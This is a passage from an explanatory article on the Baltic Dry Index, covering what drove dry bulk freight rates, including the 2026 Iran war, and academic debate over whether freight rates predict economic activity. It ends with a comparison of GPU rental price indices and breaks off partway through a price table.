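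Bad weather can push freight rates up if it mainly delays ships, or down if it mainly delays cargoes. In early September 2026, typhoons delayed ships in the Pacific just as Australian mines were increasing their exports after maintenance. The broker Thurlestone Shipping called this combination "something of a perfect storm", gCaptain reported, and Capesize rates rose by over 8% in a day. In late March, the threat of Cyclone Narelle discouraged charterers in the Pacific from looking for ships. Unhired ships accumulated, which put downward pressure on rates, according to Daily Cargo News' *Baltic Exchange Weekly Report* (2026).

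Longer routes raise demand in tonne-miles even if the tonnage stays the same. Guinea is about three times as far from China by sea as Western Australia is, so each tonne of Guinean ore ties up a ship for much longer. *Chokepoint turmoil amplifies dry bulk market tightness* (Arias, 2026) counts Guinea's growing exports of iron ore and bauxite among the lasting causes of high Capesize rates in 2026. Detours also raise tonne-mile demand. UNCTAD attributes the 2024 surge in dry bulk rates partly to ships avoiding the Red Sea, and partly to strong demand for coal, grain and fertiliser and slow fleet growth.

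Less traffic through a canal or strait raises rates only when the trade continues by a longer route or waits in a queue. Arias points out that if cargoes disappear because the economy is weak, demand for ships falls. In September 2026, low rainfall reduced traffic through the Panama Canal. The canal authority cut the larger locks to nine ships a day and planned to reduce the older ones from 25 to 23. The cargoes still had to travel, so Arias expected longer waits and higher Panamax rates.

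### The effect of the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz was soon closed to most shipping. The BDI fell during the war's first month, although the press often cited the war as a reason for the high freight rates that year.

| Date in 2026 | BDI | Change since 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 2,140 | |
| 3 March | 2,242 | +5% |
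| 6 March | 2,010 | −6% |
| 13 March | 2,028 | −5% |
| 27 March | 2,031 | −5% |
| 6 May | 2,991 | +40% |
| 3 September | 3,488 | +63% |
| 25 November | 3,107 | +45% |

Carvalho (2026), in *Baltic Dry Index Up for 3rd Day*, linked the rise on 3 March to the closure of the strait and the longer routes ships had to take. The rise lasted only days. Prices per tonne also went up that week, but Daily Cargo News explained that much of the increase covered fuel costs rather than adding to shipowners' earnings. It also reported that Capesize rates rose in the second week when oil passed $100 a barrel and fell back when oil became cheaper. Higher fuel costs do not raise the BDI directly, because it contains only time-charter rates.

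The Strait of Hormuz matters much less for dry bulk than for oil. The shipping association BIMCO estimated that about 4% of dry bulk demand normally passes through the strait, and that the closure had trapped around 210 ships, or 1% of the fleet, in the Persian Gulf. In its April forecast, carried in Maritime Logistics Professional's *Strait of Hormuz Closure Curbs Dry Bulk Demand* (2026), BIMCO expected a reopening to add about 2.5 percentage points to demand growth in 2026 but only 1 point to supply growth. A continued closure would therefore have removed more demand than supply, and with the illustrative elasticities, the 1.5-point difference would lower rates by about 6%.

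The pattern across ship classes also suggests that the closure was not the main cause of the later rise. According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions Impact Bulk Carriers*, the smaller ships depend most on the strait, with 7% of Supramax demand and 5% of Panamax demand exposed to it. Yet Capesizes led the rally, and Supramax rates rose more gradually. In May, an S&P Global Energy analyst quoted in *Dry-Bulk Shipping Rates Hit Two-Year High on Capesize Demand* (Gemmell, 2026) attributed the rise to a shortage of ships in the Pacific, disrupted Brazilian ore exports and the hedging of future freight rates. The shipbroker Ifchor Galbraiths told Gemmell that the war had amplified market moves and lifted sentiment.

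The war also had indirect effects that could raise rates. Gas became scarcer and more expensive, so some countries burned more coal, which Capesizes and Panamaxes carry. Expensive fuel gave operators a reason to slow their ships down. The war also delayed the return of dry bulk ships to the Red Sea. BIMCO estimated that a full return would cut tonne-mile demand by 2%, which in the illustrative market would lower rates by about 8%. The closure of Hormuz probably reduced dry bulk rates slightly, while these indirect effects increased them. Nobody has reliably separated the effects of the war from those of the ore trade and the weather, so the whole rise since February cannot be attributed to the war.

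### Ordering and overbuilding

The long delay between ordering a ship and receiving it makes it easy for owners to build too many. High rates encourage them to order, the ships arrive together years later, and rates fall even if demand has held up.

In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) used data from 1976 to 2010 to test whether owners anticipate this. They calculated the excess return on owning a ship, which is the income from hiring it out plus any change in its resale value, minus the return on US Treasury bills. For example, an owner who pays $60 million for a ship, earns $10 million in a year after costs and could then sell it for $40 million has lost about 17%, before subtracting the Treasury bill return.

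Greenwood and Hanson found that high earnings coincided with high ship prices and heavy ordering, and that low returns followed. If owners fully expected high rates to fade, they would pay only a little more for a ship during a boom, and booms would not lead to predictable losses.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute the pattern to two mistakes by shipowners. Owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they partly neglect the ships that their competitors will order in response to the same high rates. The second mistake is easy to make in an industry where the largest firm owns only around 3% of the fleet. Suppose a hundred equal owners each expand by 5%. An owner who considers only their own order expects the world fleet to grow by 0.05% and rates to fall by 0.2%. Once all the ships arrive, the fleet is 5% larger and rates have fallen by about 20%. The researchers needed both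 mistakes to fit their model to the data, although modest errors were enough to produce large swings in prices and ordering.

Doshchyn repeated the test with data up to 2020 and found much weaker evidence. During economic expansions, none of the three measures (earnings, ship prices and ordering) reliably predicted returns. In recessions, low earnings and low ship prices predicted high returns. A typical fall in earnings (one standard deviation) was followed by an excess return about 21 percentage points higher over the next two years.

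Doshchyn argues that this is because owners run out of cash in a recession. Some have to sell ships to pay their debts, but the likely buyers are other shipowners who are also short of money. Ships then sell for less than they are worth, which benefits anyone who can afford to buy one. As evidence, he shows that auctions of ships seized by creditors rise sharply in recessions. His explanation does not depend on owners being too optimistic during booms.

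The two studies differ for three reasons. Doshchyn had ten more years of data. He also used a stricter statistical test, because two-year returns calculated every month overlap almost completely and are far from independent. Finally, the standard ship behind the price series had grown from 60,000 to 76,000 tonnes, and he adjusted the data differently for this. That adjustment alone reduced the estimated effect of earnings by about 40% in the original period.

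Doshchyn's evidence is less decisive on ordering, the measure most closely connected with overbuilding. Over the whole period, heavy ordering predicted lower returns two years ahead. The estimated effect was somewhat smaller in expansions than in recessions, but the difference could easily be chance, and his ordering data begin only in 1996. His study therefore casts more doubt on the idea that high earnings lead to losses than on the idea that heavy ordering does.

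The two studies differ on whether buyers pay too much for ships, but in both, high earnings fade as new ships arrive. In Doshchyn's data, the correlation between a Panamax's earnings in one month and the next is 0.97, but it drops to 0.44 after a year and 0.17 after two. Moutzouris and Nomikos found that earnings tend to grow less, or fall, after periods when they are high relative to ship prices. Today's freight rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate in two years. The number of ships on order helps, since it shows roughly how much capacity is coming.

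In October 2026, BIMCO forecast that if the Strait of Hormuz stays closed, demand for ships will grow by 0.5% to 2.5% in 2027 and supply by 3% to 4%, as reported in MarineLink's *Dry Bulk Market* (2026). At the middle of each range, supply would grow 2 percentage points faster than demand, which would cut rates by about 8% in the illustrative market. Reopening the strait would add 1 percentage point to both growth rates, leaving the gap unchanged. Shipyards will deliver more Capesizes in particular, the class that did most to raise the BDI in 2026.

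### The 2008 peak and the 2016 low

The BDI reached its record high of 11,793 points on 20 May 2008. China's steel output had more than doubled between 2003 and 2007, and its mills were importing ore from as far away as Brazil. Long queues at Australian coal and ore ports kept many ships idle. The fleet had almost no spare capacity, so charterers bid the average Capesize rate up to about $234,000 a day in early June.

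By 5 December the index had fallen 94%, to 663 points, and a Capesize earned about $2,300 a day. Chinese steel output in October was about 17% lower than a year earlier, and mills used up stocks of ore instead of importing more. The financial crisis also made banks reluctant to issue letters of credit, the guarantees of payment that many sellers require before they ship a cargo. The queues also shortened, which returned ships to the market just as cargoes became scarce.

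With elasticities of 0.1 and 0.15, a 94% fall in freight rates would require demand for shipping to halve, which did not happen. Both elasticities must have been much smaller near the peak. If they had added up to only 0.05, a fall in demand of about 13% would have been enough. The formula can therefore badly underestimate price changes when the fleet is fully used.

The boom affected the market long after rates collapsed, because many ships ordered during the boom were delivered after the crash. At its height, owners' orders over twelve months, minus cancellations and scrapped ships, equalled about 42% of the existing fleet, judging by the maximum in Doshchyn's data. The average since 1996 was 7%. Owners ordered more ships when rates partly recovered. The combined deadweight of the world's bulk carriers grew from about 390 million tonnes at the start of 2008 to about 780 million at the start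 of 2016, while cargo grew far more slowly.

The BDI fell to its record low of 290 points on 10 February 2016. China's steel output had declined in 2015 and its coal imports had dropped by about 30%. The low came during the Chinese New Year holiday, normally a quiet time for shipping. Under the formula then in use, 290 points corresponded to an average of roughly $2,600 a day across four classes of ship. Doshchyn puts a Panamax's crew costs alone at around $6,000 a day in 2011 prices, so a typical owner lost money on every day of hire. Many kept their ships working anyway, because laying up a ship and bringing it back into service also cost money.

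Weak Chinese demand and years of building too many ships contributed to the Baltic Dry Index's record low in February 2016. Economists still dispute what the low meant for the world economy. Owners responded by scrapping old ships, and Chinese imports recovered during the year. By November the index had passed 1,200 points, more than four times its February level.

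## How well the index has predicted economic activity

The BDI fell to a record low in February 2016, yet world output kept growing that year and grew faster the next. If freight rates lead the world economy, a deep recession should have followed. One miss proves little, so economists have tested freight rates against decades of data. The results depend heavily on what the economists try to predict, how far ahead, and whether the data run past 2010.

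The tests also differ in strictness. In an in-sample test, a researcher fits a formula to the whole record and measures how closely it matches. In an out-of-sample test, the researcher makes each forecast using only earlier data, then compares it with what happened. The out-of-sample test is stricter because a formula can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

### Early tests on share prices and output

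*The Baltic Dry Index as a Predictor of Global Stock Returns* (Bakshi, Panayotov and Skoulakis, 2011), the best-known early study, found that growth in the BDI over three months predicted growth in world economic activity. Faster BDI growth also tended to come before higher stock and commodity returns over the next month and quarter, but that relationship disappeared at six months. According to a summary by the investment writer LeCompte, the data covered 35 stock indexes and three commodity indexes from May 1985 to September 2010.

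The sample includes the crash of 2008. The BDI had lost more than half its value by mid-September that year, and share prices fell hardest in the following weeks. An episode that large strongly influences any correlation. Still, a lead of one to three months is plausible, since charterers hire ships some weeks before loading them.

In *New Evidence on the Information and Predictive Content of the Baltic Dry Index*, Apergis and Payne (2013) studied the G7 countries from 1985 to 2012. They estimated that, in the long run, a 10% higher BDI was associated with about 1.7% higher industrial production. They also found Granger causality in both directions, meaning that past values of each series improved predictions of the other. Freight rates therefore seem to follow output as well as lead it.

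Apergis and Payne's out-of-sample test is weak. It covers only 2012 and compares forecasts that use the BDI with forecasts that use oil prices or a world share index. At the longest horizon, the typical error for industrial production was 3% smaller with the BDI than with oil prices and 5% smaller than with the share index. They did not include a model without any of the three, so the test does not show whether the BDI improved on a forecast based only on past industrial production.

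*Can the Baltic Dry Index predict foreign exchange rates?* (2020) reports that the index helped predict most of the exchange rates studied, both in and out of sample. But a series that helps predict financial prices may still give poor warning of changes in factory output or trade.

### How Kilian built his index

Much of the academic work on freight rates and the world economy uses an index that the economist Lutz Kilian published in 2009. He needed a monthly measure of demand for industrial raw materials to separate oil price changes caused by world demand from those caused by oil supply.

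*Modeling Fluctuations in the Global Demand for Commodities* (Kilian and Zhou, 2018) explains why freight rates might be a useful measure of global economic activity. Strong demand for raw materials pushes rates up. Freight rates also automatically reflect demand from China and other emerging economies, whereas a measure built from national statistics needs reliable figures and a way to weight each country.

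Kilian built the index in three steps:

1. He averaged the monthly changes in the logarithms of many voyage rates, which differed by cargo, route and ship size, and added up the averages from January 1968. From January 2008 he used the change in the BDI alone.
2. He adjusted the running total for inflation, using US consumer prices.
3. He fitted a straight line through the result and subtracted it, to remove the long-run fall in shipping costs. What remains is the index, in per cent above or below trend.

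With *x* for the running total and CPI for the US consumer price index, the intended formula is:

**Index = *x* − log(CPI) − trend**

The running total adds up changes in logarithms, so it is already a logarithm. Kilian's program mistakenly took the logarithm of *x* again.

A single logarithm turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, whatever the starting value of the series, but a double logarithm does not. The table shows how much the index changes when the BDI halves, before the adjustments for inflation and trend. The last two columns use different base months, though the choice of base month should not affect the result.

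| BDI halves | Logged once | Logged twice, January 1968 = 1 | Logged twice, January 1973 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8,000 to 4,000 | −0.69 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| From 800 to 400 | −0.69 | −0.65 | −1.20 |

The mistake thus made a fall from a low level look several times worse than the same percentage fall from a high one.

Kilian had published the finished index but not the running total used to calculate it. In *Measuring Global Economic Activity*, Hamilton (2019) worked out that from 2008 the index had to follow a formula containing the BDI, consumer prices and three unknown constants. He estimated the constants from the published values and reproduced the index exactly. By then dozens of studies had used the index, and none had noticed the second logarithm. Someone might have found the error years earlier if the running total had been public.

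Kilian (2019), in *Measuring Global Real Economic Activity*, confirmed that it was a coding mistake and issued a corrected index. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, was still publishing the corrected version in 2026.

### Hamilton's tests

Hamilton's other criticisms also apply to the corrected index. Kilian's third step assumes that inflation-adjusted freight rates keep returning to a straight-line trend. Hamilton tested this assumption with data from January 1968 to June 2018. He could not reject, at the 10% level, the hypothesis that shocks to freight rates have permanent effects. He did reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that rates return to such a trend.

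If shocks are permanent, the fitted line keeps moving as new data arrive. Hamilton showed that the line fitted to data up to August 2009 differs from the one fitted to data up to June 2018. A month that looked normal at the time can later appear to have been a slump, even though its freight rates haven't changed.

The index's most conspicuous failure came in 2016. *Energy Markets and Global Economic Conditions* (Baumeister, Korobilis and Lee, 2020) put the corrected index at 159% below trend early that year, compared with 75% below at the bottom of the financial crisis in 2009. These figures are logarithms multiplied by 100. In ordinary percentages, freight rates were about 80% below trend in 2016 and 53% below in 2009.

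No major country's output data show a worse slump in 2016 than in 2009. Hamilton measured industrial production in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and six large emerging economies. He found sluggish growth in 2015 and 2016 but no separate world recession, and attributed the record low in freight rates largely to an oversized fleet. When he replaced the straight-line trend with the two-year change in freight rates, the 2016 slump still looked severe, but no longer worse than the one during the financial crisis.

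He then checked how well each measure matched annual growth in world GDP from 1971 to 2017. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | R², December value | R², June value |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, two-year change | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Freight rates after inflation, two-year change | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Kilian's original index | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Kilian's corrected index | 0.03 | 0.01 |

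Comparing December figures for both understates the value of freight rates, which are available sooner than industrial production. In January a forecaster knows December's freight rates but, on Hamilton's assumption, industrial production only up to June. Even so, June's industrial production fit the year's GDP growth better (0.38) than December's freight rates did on any of the three measures.

This result makes industrial production look slightly better than it is, because industrial output is part of GDP and Hamilton used revised figures instead of the first estimates a forecaster would have had. However, the CPB, a Dutch government research institute, publishes a similar world series only two months late, so a forecaster does not have to rely on figures from June.

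Hamilton's last test concerned commodity prices, which are closer to what Kilian designed the index for. He used eight monthly series: broad price indexes for energy, non-energy commodities, agriculture and base metals, and the prices of crude oil, soybeans, aluminium and copper. For each series, he tested whether adding the previous three months of an activity measure improved a prediction based on the series' own recent values. Industrial production improved the predictions for seven of the eight at the 5% significance level, all except aluminium. The original freight index improved none, and the corrected index improved three: agriculture, base metals and copper.

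### Kilian's replies

Kilian reran his 2009 study with the corrected index and got almost the same estimates of how oil prices respond to supply and demand, and of the effects on US GDP and inflation. Zhou got similarly stable results with a later model of the oil market. This is a good defence of that research, which explains past oil prices and depends mainly on the timing of booms and slumps, but it does not show that the index can forecast.

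Kilian also argued that the correction makes the 2016 fall smaller relative to 2008 and so relieves Hamilton's main concern. But the figures of 159% and 75% below trend come from the corrected index, so most of the concern remains.

Kilian argued that an oversized fleet is a delayed result of demand rather than a separate cause of low freight rates, because owners order ships when demand has raised rates. He may be right about the cause, but this does not help a forecaster, because rates that are low in 2016 due to orders placed years earlier are poor evidence about demand in 2016. Kilian and Zhou acknowledge that the shipbuilding cycle exaggerates both the rises and the falls in the index, but they consider the effect secondary because the fleet has generally stayed within 20% of its long-run trend while freight rates have swung far more. Yet with the illustrative elasticities used earlier,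 a fleet only 5% larger lowers rates by about 20%.

Kilian's strongest objection is to using GDP as the target. He designed his index to detect shifts in demand for commodities, and GDP can grow without such shifts. Kilian and Zhou note that private services rose from 51.8% of US value added in 1970 to 74.1% in 2015, while the share of private goods producers fell from 31.4% to 18.9%. A country that adds software firms and hospitals needs little extra iron ore. This explains why freight rates match GDP poorly, and it means commentators should not treat the BDI as a guide to GDP.

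Kilian also argued that industrial production is the wrong benchmark, because factories order raw materials before they increase output, so freight rates should move first. Hamilton replied that Kilian and Zhou had offered no statistical evidence that they do. In his own test, the June values of both versions of Kilian's index had a slightly negative relationship with GDP growth for the year.

Kilian also criticised Hamilton's two-year changes, which imply a recession in 2005, when the world economy was booming, and a long one after 2009. An invented example shows how the 2005 result can arise. If a freight rate jumps from $10 to $30 a tonne and then settles at $20, the measure shows a fall of a third two years after the peak, although the rate is still twice its original level. Kilian is right about this weakness, but his straight-line trend produced a false slump in 2016. Whether freight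 rates count as "low" depends on the baseline, and neither economist has found one that works for the whole period.

### Freight rates and cargo in early 2016

Kilian and Zhou also argued that the 2016 reading reflected a real fall in trade. The BDI dropped by 41% between December 2015 and February 2016. Over the same two months, the dollar value of China's iron ore imports fell by 37% while the price of ore rose by 14%, which implies that the tonnage fell by 45% (0.63 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 0.55). They attributed part of the fall in tonnage to an accident in November 2015 at the Samarco mine in Brazil, which removed about 4% of the world's iron ore trade, and much of the rest to a temporary drop in demand.

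China's customs service also reports tonnage, which fell by much less. Imports fell 24%, from 96.3 million tonnes in December, a record at the time, to 73.6 million in February. The 45% estimate is probably too high because buyers often pay prices set weeks before the ore arrives. February is also a short month and included the New Year holiday. Imports for January and February together were about 6% higher than a year earlier.

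World seaborne trade also grew in 2016, by 2.6% according to UNCTAD's figures at the time, whereas it had shrunk by about 4.5% in 2009. The BDI was therefore misleading about cargo volumes in 2016 as well as about GDP.

### Forecasts without hindsight

The freight index's best forecasting results were for oil prices. Baumeister and colleagues repeated earlier tests that had established the index's reputation, using a model with monthly data on world oil production, oil inventories, the inflation-adjusted oil price and Kilian's corrected index. They estimated the model on data from 1973 to 1991, forecast the price, then added a month of data and repeated the process. They compared the results with a forecast that the price would not change.

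The measure of accuracy was mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which gives large misses extra weight. From 1992 to mid-2010, the model's error for the price US refiners pay for imported crude was 32% lower than the no-change forecast's at one month and 22% lower at three months. Extending the test to August 2018 shrank these gains to 13% and 4%. A 13% cut in squared error makes the typical miss only about 7% smaller. For Brent crude, the main world benchmark, the model did not beat the no-change forecast at any horizon.

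The BDI itself may be part of the problem. Baumeister and colleagues replaced Kilian's index with the common movement in 61 individual freight rates, and forecasts over the longer period improved at every horizon. Hamilton also found that if Kilian had kept averaging voyage rates instead of switching to the BDI, his index would have been less volatile after 2008 and would have fallen less in 2016.

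Fuel is a likely explanation, since voyage rates include its cost and the BDI's time-charter rates do not. If fuel makes up half the price of a voyage and the ship's daily earnings fall by 40%, the voyage price falls by only 20%. But Kilian and Zhou say that using voyage rates would have produced a very similar fall over those two months in 2016.

Baumeister and Guérin (2020) ran the most thorough test for world GDP in *A Comparison of Monthly Global Indicators for Forecasting Growth*. They forecast growth for every quarter from 1990 to 2018 and compared five indicators with a benchmark that uses only past GDP growth. For the freight index, they recalculated the trend at each date using only the data up to that date. The table gives each indicator's mean squared error divided by the benchmark's, using the better of the two models they tried. A value below 1 means the indicator improved the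 forecast.

| Indicator | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian's corrected index | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| World industrial production | 1.01 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| World steel production | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Commodity prices | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Composite of 16 series | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The freight index beat the benchmark only at one quarter ahead, by 4%, and the difference was not statistically significant. At two years ahead, it made the forecasts much worse. Most of the added error came after 2010, when the index's swings grew larger. The composite, which did best at all four horizons, contains no freight rates.

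Industrial production also did little better than the benchmark, so Hamilton's strong in-sample results for it don't carry over to forecasts of quarterly growth. His case against freight rates is therefore better supported than his case for industrial production.

The freight index did somewhat better for the OECD countries as a group. One of the two models cut the squared error by 11% at one quarter ahead and 9% at two, though neither gain was statistically significant. A lead of one or two quarters is roughly what one would expect if firms ship raw materials before they use them. But the index gave no improvement at any horizon for the United States, or for Canada, a large exporter of commodities.

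### Trade estimated from ship-tracking signals

Forecasters can now estimate cargo volumes from ships' radio broadcasts instead of inferring them from prices. Under international rules, ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages must carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity, position, speed and draught (how deep they sit in the water). This automatic identification system (AIS) is meant to prevent collisions, but shore stations and satellites also pick up the signals.

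Analysts turn these signals into trade figures by drawing boundaries around ports, recording when each ship enters and leaves, and comparing its draught before and after. A Capesize that arrives at an Australian ore terminal high in the water and leaves much deeper has almost certainly loaded ore. The ship's deadweight sets an upper limit on the tonnage. The International Monetary Fund paper *World Seaborne Trade in Real Time* (Cerdeiro, Komaromi, Liu and Saeed, 2020) used this method to build world estimates and reported a good fit with official trade statistics for many countries and for the world as a whole.

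Ship tracking measures cargo that is actually at sea, but freight rates are available earlier. The Baltic Exchange's rate for a cargo from Brazil to China comes three or four weeks before the ship sails, which is the earliest that tracking can record the cargo. Chinese customs can count it only after it arrives, more than a month after sailing.

| | BDI | Ship-tracking estimates | Customs statistics |
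|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Price of hiring a ship | Tonnes moved, estimated | Tonnes and value declared |
| When a cargo first counts | Often weeks before loading | At departure | At the border |
| Publication | Same day | Within days | Weeks later |
| Main weakness | Mixes demand with the supply of ships | Errors in draught and cargo type | Late, and subject to revision |

Tracking has its own errors. Crews enter the draught by hand and sometimes forget to update it. Ships take on seawater as ballast when they sail empty, which hides part of the change in weight. The signal does not include the type of cargo, so analysts infer it from the type of ship and the terminal. Some crews switch off their transmitters, and jamming in war zones can make ships appear far from where they are. Good satellite coverage began only around 2010, so analysts can test tracking estimates against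 fewer recessions than they can the BDI, which goes back to 1985.

FRED describes Kilian's index as a possible proxy for the volume of shipping in industrial commodities. That is a reasonable use for the 1970s or 1980s, when nobody could count cargoes worldwide as they sailed, but direct estimates of volume are better for recent years. Kilian has since helped develop a monthly index of the volume of container trade to and from North America (Kilian, Nomikos and Zhou, 2021). It covers mainly manufactured goods, which the BDI leaves out.

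### What the index is good for

Average forecast errors do not measure how well an index warns of recessions. Suppose a forecaster had warned of a world recession whenever Kilian's corrected index fell as far below trend as it had in 2009. According to Baumeister and colleagues, it fell that far in early 2016, in February 2019 (88% below) and in February 2020 (115% below). The first two warnings would have been false alarms. The third would have come just before a world recession, but the cause was a pandemic that had already closed many Chinese factories. All three lows came around the Chinese New Year, so a forecaster should at least compare February with earlier Februaries.

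The BDI also gave no warning of the US recession that began after December 2007. It reached its record high in May 2008, five months into the recession. Its collapse began in June, before the worst of the fall in world trade at the end of the year, so it gave forecasters some notice of the recession's most severe phase.

| Target | Horizon | Value of freight rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hiring dry bulk ships | Same day | High: the BDI measures this directly |
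| Stock and commodity returns | 1 to 3 months | Some in data up to 2010; vanishes by 6 months |
| Price of US oil imports | 1 to 3 months | Good before 2010, slight since; none for Brent |
| Cargo volumes | Current month | Low: tracking estimates are more direct |
| Output of OECD countries | 1 to 2 quarters | Possible but unproven |
| World GDP | 1 quarter | Very small at best |
| World GDP | 1 year or more | None: forecasts get worse |

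The BDI is therefore most useful as a prompt to look at other data. A sharp change over one to three months shows that cargo demand, the fleet or the time ships spend waiting has changed, and ship-tracking data can help identify which. The New York Fed also gives the BDI a limited role, as one of many inputs to its supply chain pressure index.

The BDI's level is much less informative than its recent change, because the level depends on the size of the fleet and on the Baltic Exchange's definitions. Even a two-year comparison made in 2026 needs care, since the new standard Capesize added about 140 points to the index that January.

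## Rental prices for AI chips as a fast signal

AI computing has had a daily price index since May 2025, when the data firm Silicon Data began tracking the cost of renting one Nvidia H100 for an hour, according to the training company AI CERTs. Several other firms now publish rental indices for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models), and some update hourly. Like the BDI, these indices give a price long before anyone can count the new chips or data centres. But they have a much shorter history than the BDI, cover a smaller part of their market, and often differ from one another.

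### The parts of the rental market

*The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the rental market into three parts. The first is short-term rental, which includes on-demand chips rented by the hour at a posted price. The second is contracts of three months to about three years, which are common among AI start-ups and smaller labs. The third is contracts of four or five years, under which large AI labs rent whole clusters, often of 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more.

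Contracts account for most of the market by value, but buyers and sellers negotiate them privately. On-demand prices are easy to collect from websites, but much of the capacity sold at those prices is what providers have left over. Providers rarely change these prices, adjusting them only when too many chips stand idle or none are left. A posted price can therefore stay flat while use rises from half of the chips to all of them. SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better quick measure of demand for on-demand rentals than the price.

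SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because both ordinary customers and large buyers who need more than they have reserved use it. On-demand rental is closer to the BDI in timing, since the BDI covers ship hires that begin within days or weeks.

### How the indices are made

| Index | Prices collected | Contract | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data H100 | Mainly advertised prices | On-demand | Neoclouds, with a separate index for hyperscalers |
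| Ornn | Completed rentals | Short-term | Mainly neoclouds |
| SemiAnalysis one-year | Survey of buyers and sellers | One year | Mainly neoclouds |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Advertised prices and the survey | Mixed | All types, with more weight on hyperscalers |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | Advertised prices | On-demand | 15 neoclouds and marketplaces |

Silicon Data collects tens of thousands of rental prices from cloud companies, brokers and marketplaces, filters out outliers and publishes a figure every US business day. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an independent guide to its data, put the neocloud price of an H100 at about $2.60 an hour in mid-2026 and the hyperscaler price at about $7.40. The guide treats the hyperscaler figure as a ceiling that rarely moves and the neocloud figure as the one that responds to shortages.

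**Ornn**, which also runs a marketplace for chips, bases its index on prices customers have paid. This avoids the gap between advertised and actual prices, but a few unusual deals can move the index on a day with little trading.

**SemiAnalysis** surveys more than 100 neoclouds and other buyers and sellers every month. It publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of prices for each type of contract. Its analysts check the results against completed deals, including some they arrange themselves.

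SemiAnalysis also has a newer hourly index. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from across the market, with each provider contributing at most one price an hour. The software rejects implausible jumps and, when a price is missing, reuses the last one for a limited time. For the H100, the index also blends in the contract survey, phasing in each new result gradually.

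**CF Benchmarks** has published the most detailed rules, although its *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) is marked as a draft. Every hour, software collects on-demand prices from the 15 providers and averages them, counting each advertised price equally. No provider is supposed to have more than 25% of the weight, but the software applies this cap only once. If one marketplace has 60 of 100 prices and another provider has 20, the cap cuts the marketplace to 25% and shares out the excess, which lifts the other provider from 20% to 37.5%.

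The rule on sudden changes is a more serious problem for early warning. It removes typing errors well, but it could also hide the kind of shock that a forecaster most wants to see. The software excludes a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% in one step, and readmits it only when its price is within 30% of the median of the remaining providers. A neocloud that raised its price from $2.50 to $3.50 would stay out until that median reached about $2.69. If 11 of the 15 providers made the same increase at once, only four would remain, one fewer than the minimum, and the index would keep repeating its last value. Staff could override the rules, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

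### Comparison with a panel of shipbrokers

The SemiAnalysis survey is the closest of these to the Baltic Exchange's panel, because both rely on people who know about private deals. But SemiAnalysis asks buyers and sellers, whereas the Exchange bars shipowners and charterers from its panels. The Exchange also gets new estimates every working day, while the SemiAnalysis survey is monthly. SemiAnalysis reported rental price increases of 15% to 20% within a month in early 2026, so a monthly survey can be badly out of date by the time the next one appears.

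Brokers' judgement is particularly useful when nothing is available to rent. If no Capesize ship is free in the Pacific, a broker can raise the estimate before anyone signs a deal. When AI chips are sold out, a program that collects rental prices from websites will find either no price or an old one. Completed rentals can also mislead, since many deals in a sold-out market are renewals. In early 2026, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before.

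However, anyone with the same list of prices can reproduce the CF Benchmarks figure, unlike an expert's opinion. In *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026), the compliance executive Ty Greenberg objects that compute has no single observable price and that nobody has to report deals. Both objections also largely apply to dry bulk shipping, where the Baltic Exchange deals with them by precisely defining a standard ship and route. An equally strict standard for chips would have to specify the number of chips, the network between them, the location, the contract length and the prepayment.

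### Why indices disagree on the same day

The best-known disagreement came in late May 2026, when Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, posted a Bloomberg chart of two H100 indices. Ornn's index had jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, while Silicon Data's had risen slowly to $2.64. News reports of a sharp fall in rental prices had used Ornn's figures, according to the *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* guide.

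Hou said that different data and methods naturally give different results. The guide's author suggests that the more volatile index probably covers a narrower part of the market. That is possible, but Hou works for a competitor, and a steadier index is not necessarily more accurate. If a brief shortage forced a few customers to pay $3.20 while most websites kept their prices unchanged, both indices would have been accurate for what they measured. The final readings were a cent apart, which is consistent with either explanation.

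Advertised and actual prices also differ persistently. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures in mid-October. An index of completed neocloud rentals, which gives larger rentals more weight, stood at $2.74 an hour, 22% below the median advertised price of $3.53.

Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found similar gaps for newer chips. In April 2026, the B200 averaged $3.82 an hour in private deals against an advertised $5.24, a discount of 27%. For the B300, the discount was 22%. A constant discount would not harm an early-warning signal, but the discount can change. If it grew from 10% to 27% while advertised prices stayed the same, actual prices would fall by 19% and an index of advertised prices would not show the drop.

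The index also depends heavily on the mix of sellers. At the guide's prices of $7.40 for hyperscalers and $2.60 for other providers, an index that gave hyperscalers 30% of the weight would stand at $4.04. Raising their weight to 40% would lift it to $4.52, an increase of 48 cents even if no provider had changed its price.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices fell for most of 2025. Silicon Data's index averaged $2.36 in June, down from $3.06 some months earlier. The one-year contract price kept falling until October and then rose quickly. The table below uses SemiAnalysis's price history. The last column is the midpoint of the one-year range.

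| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd quarter 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
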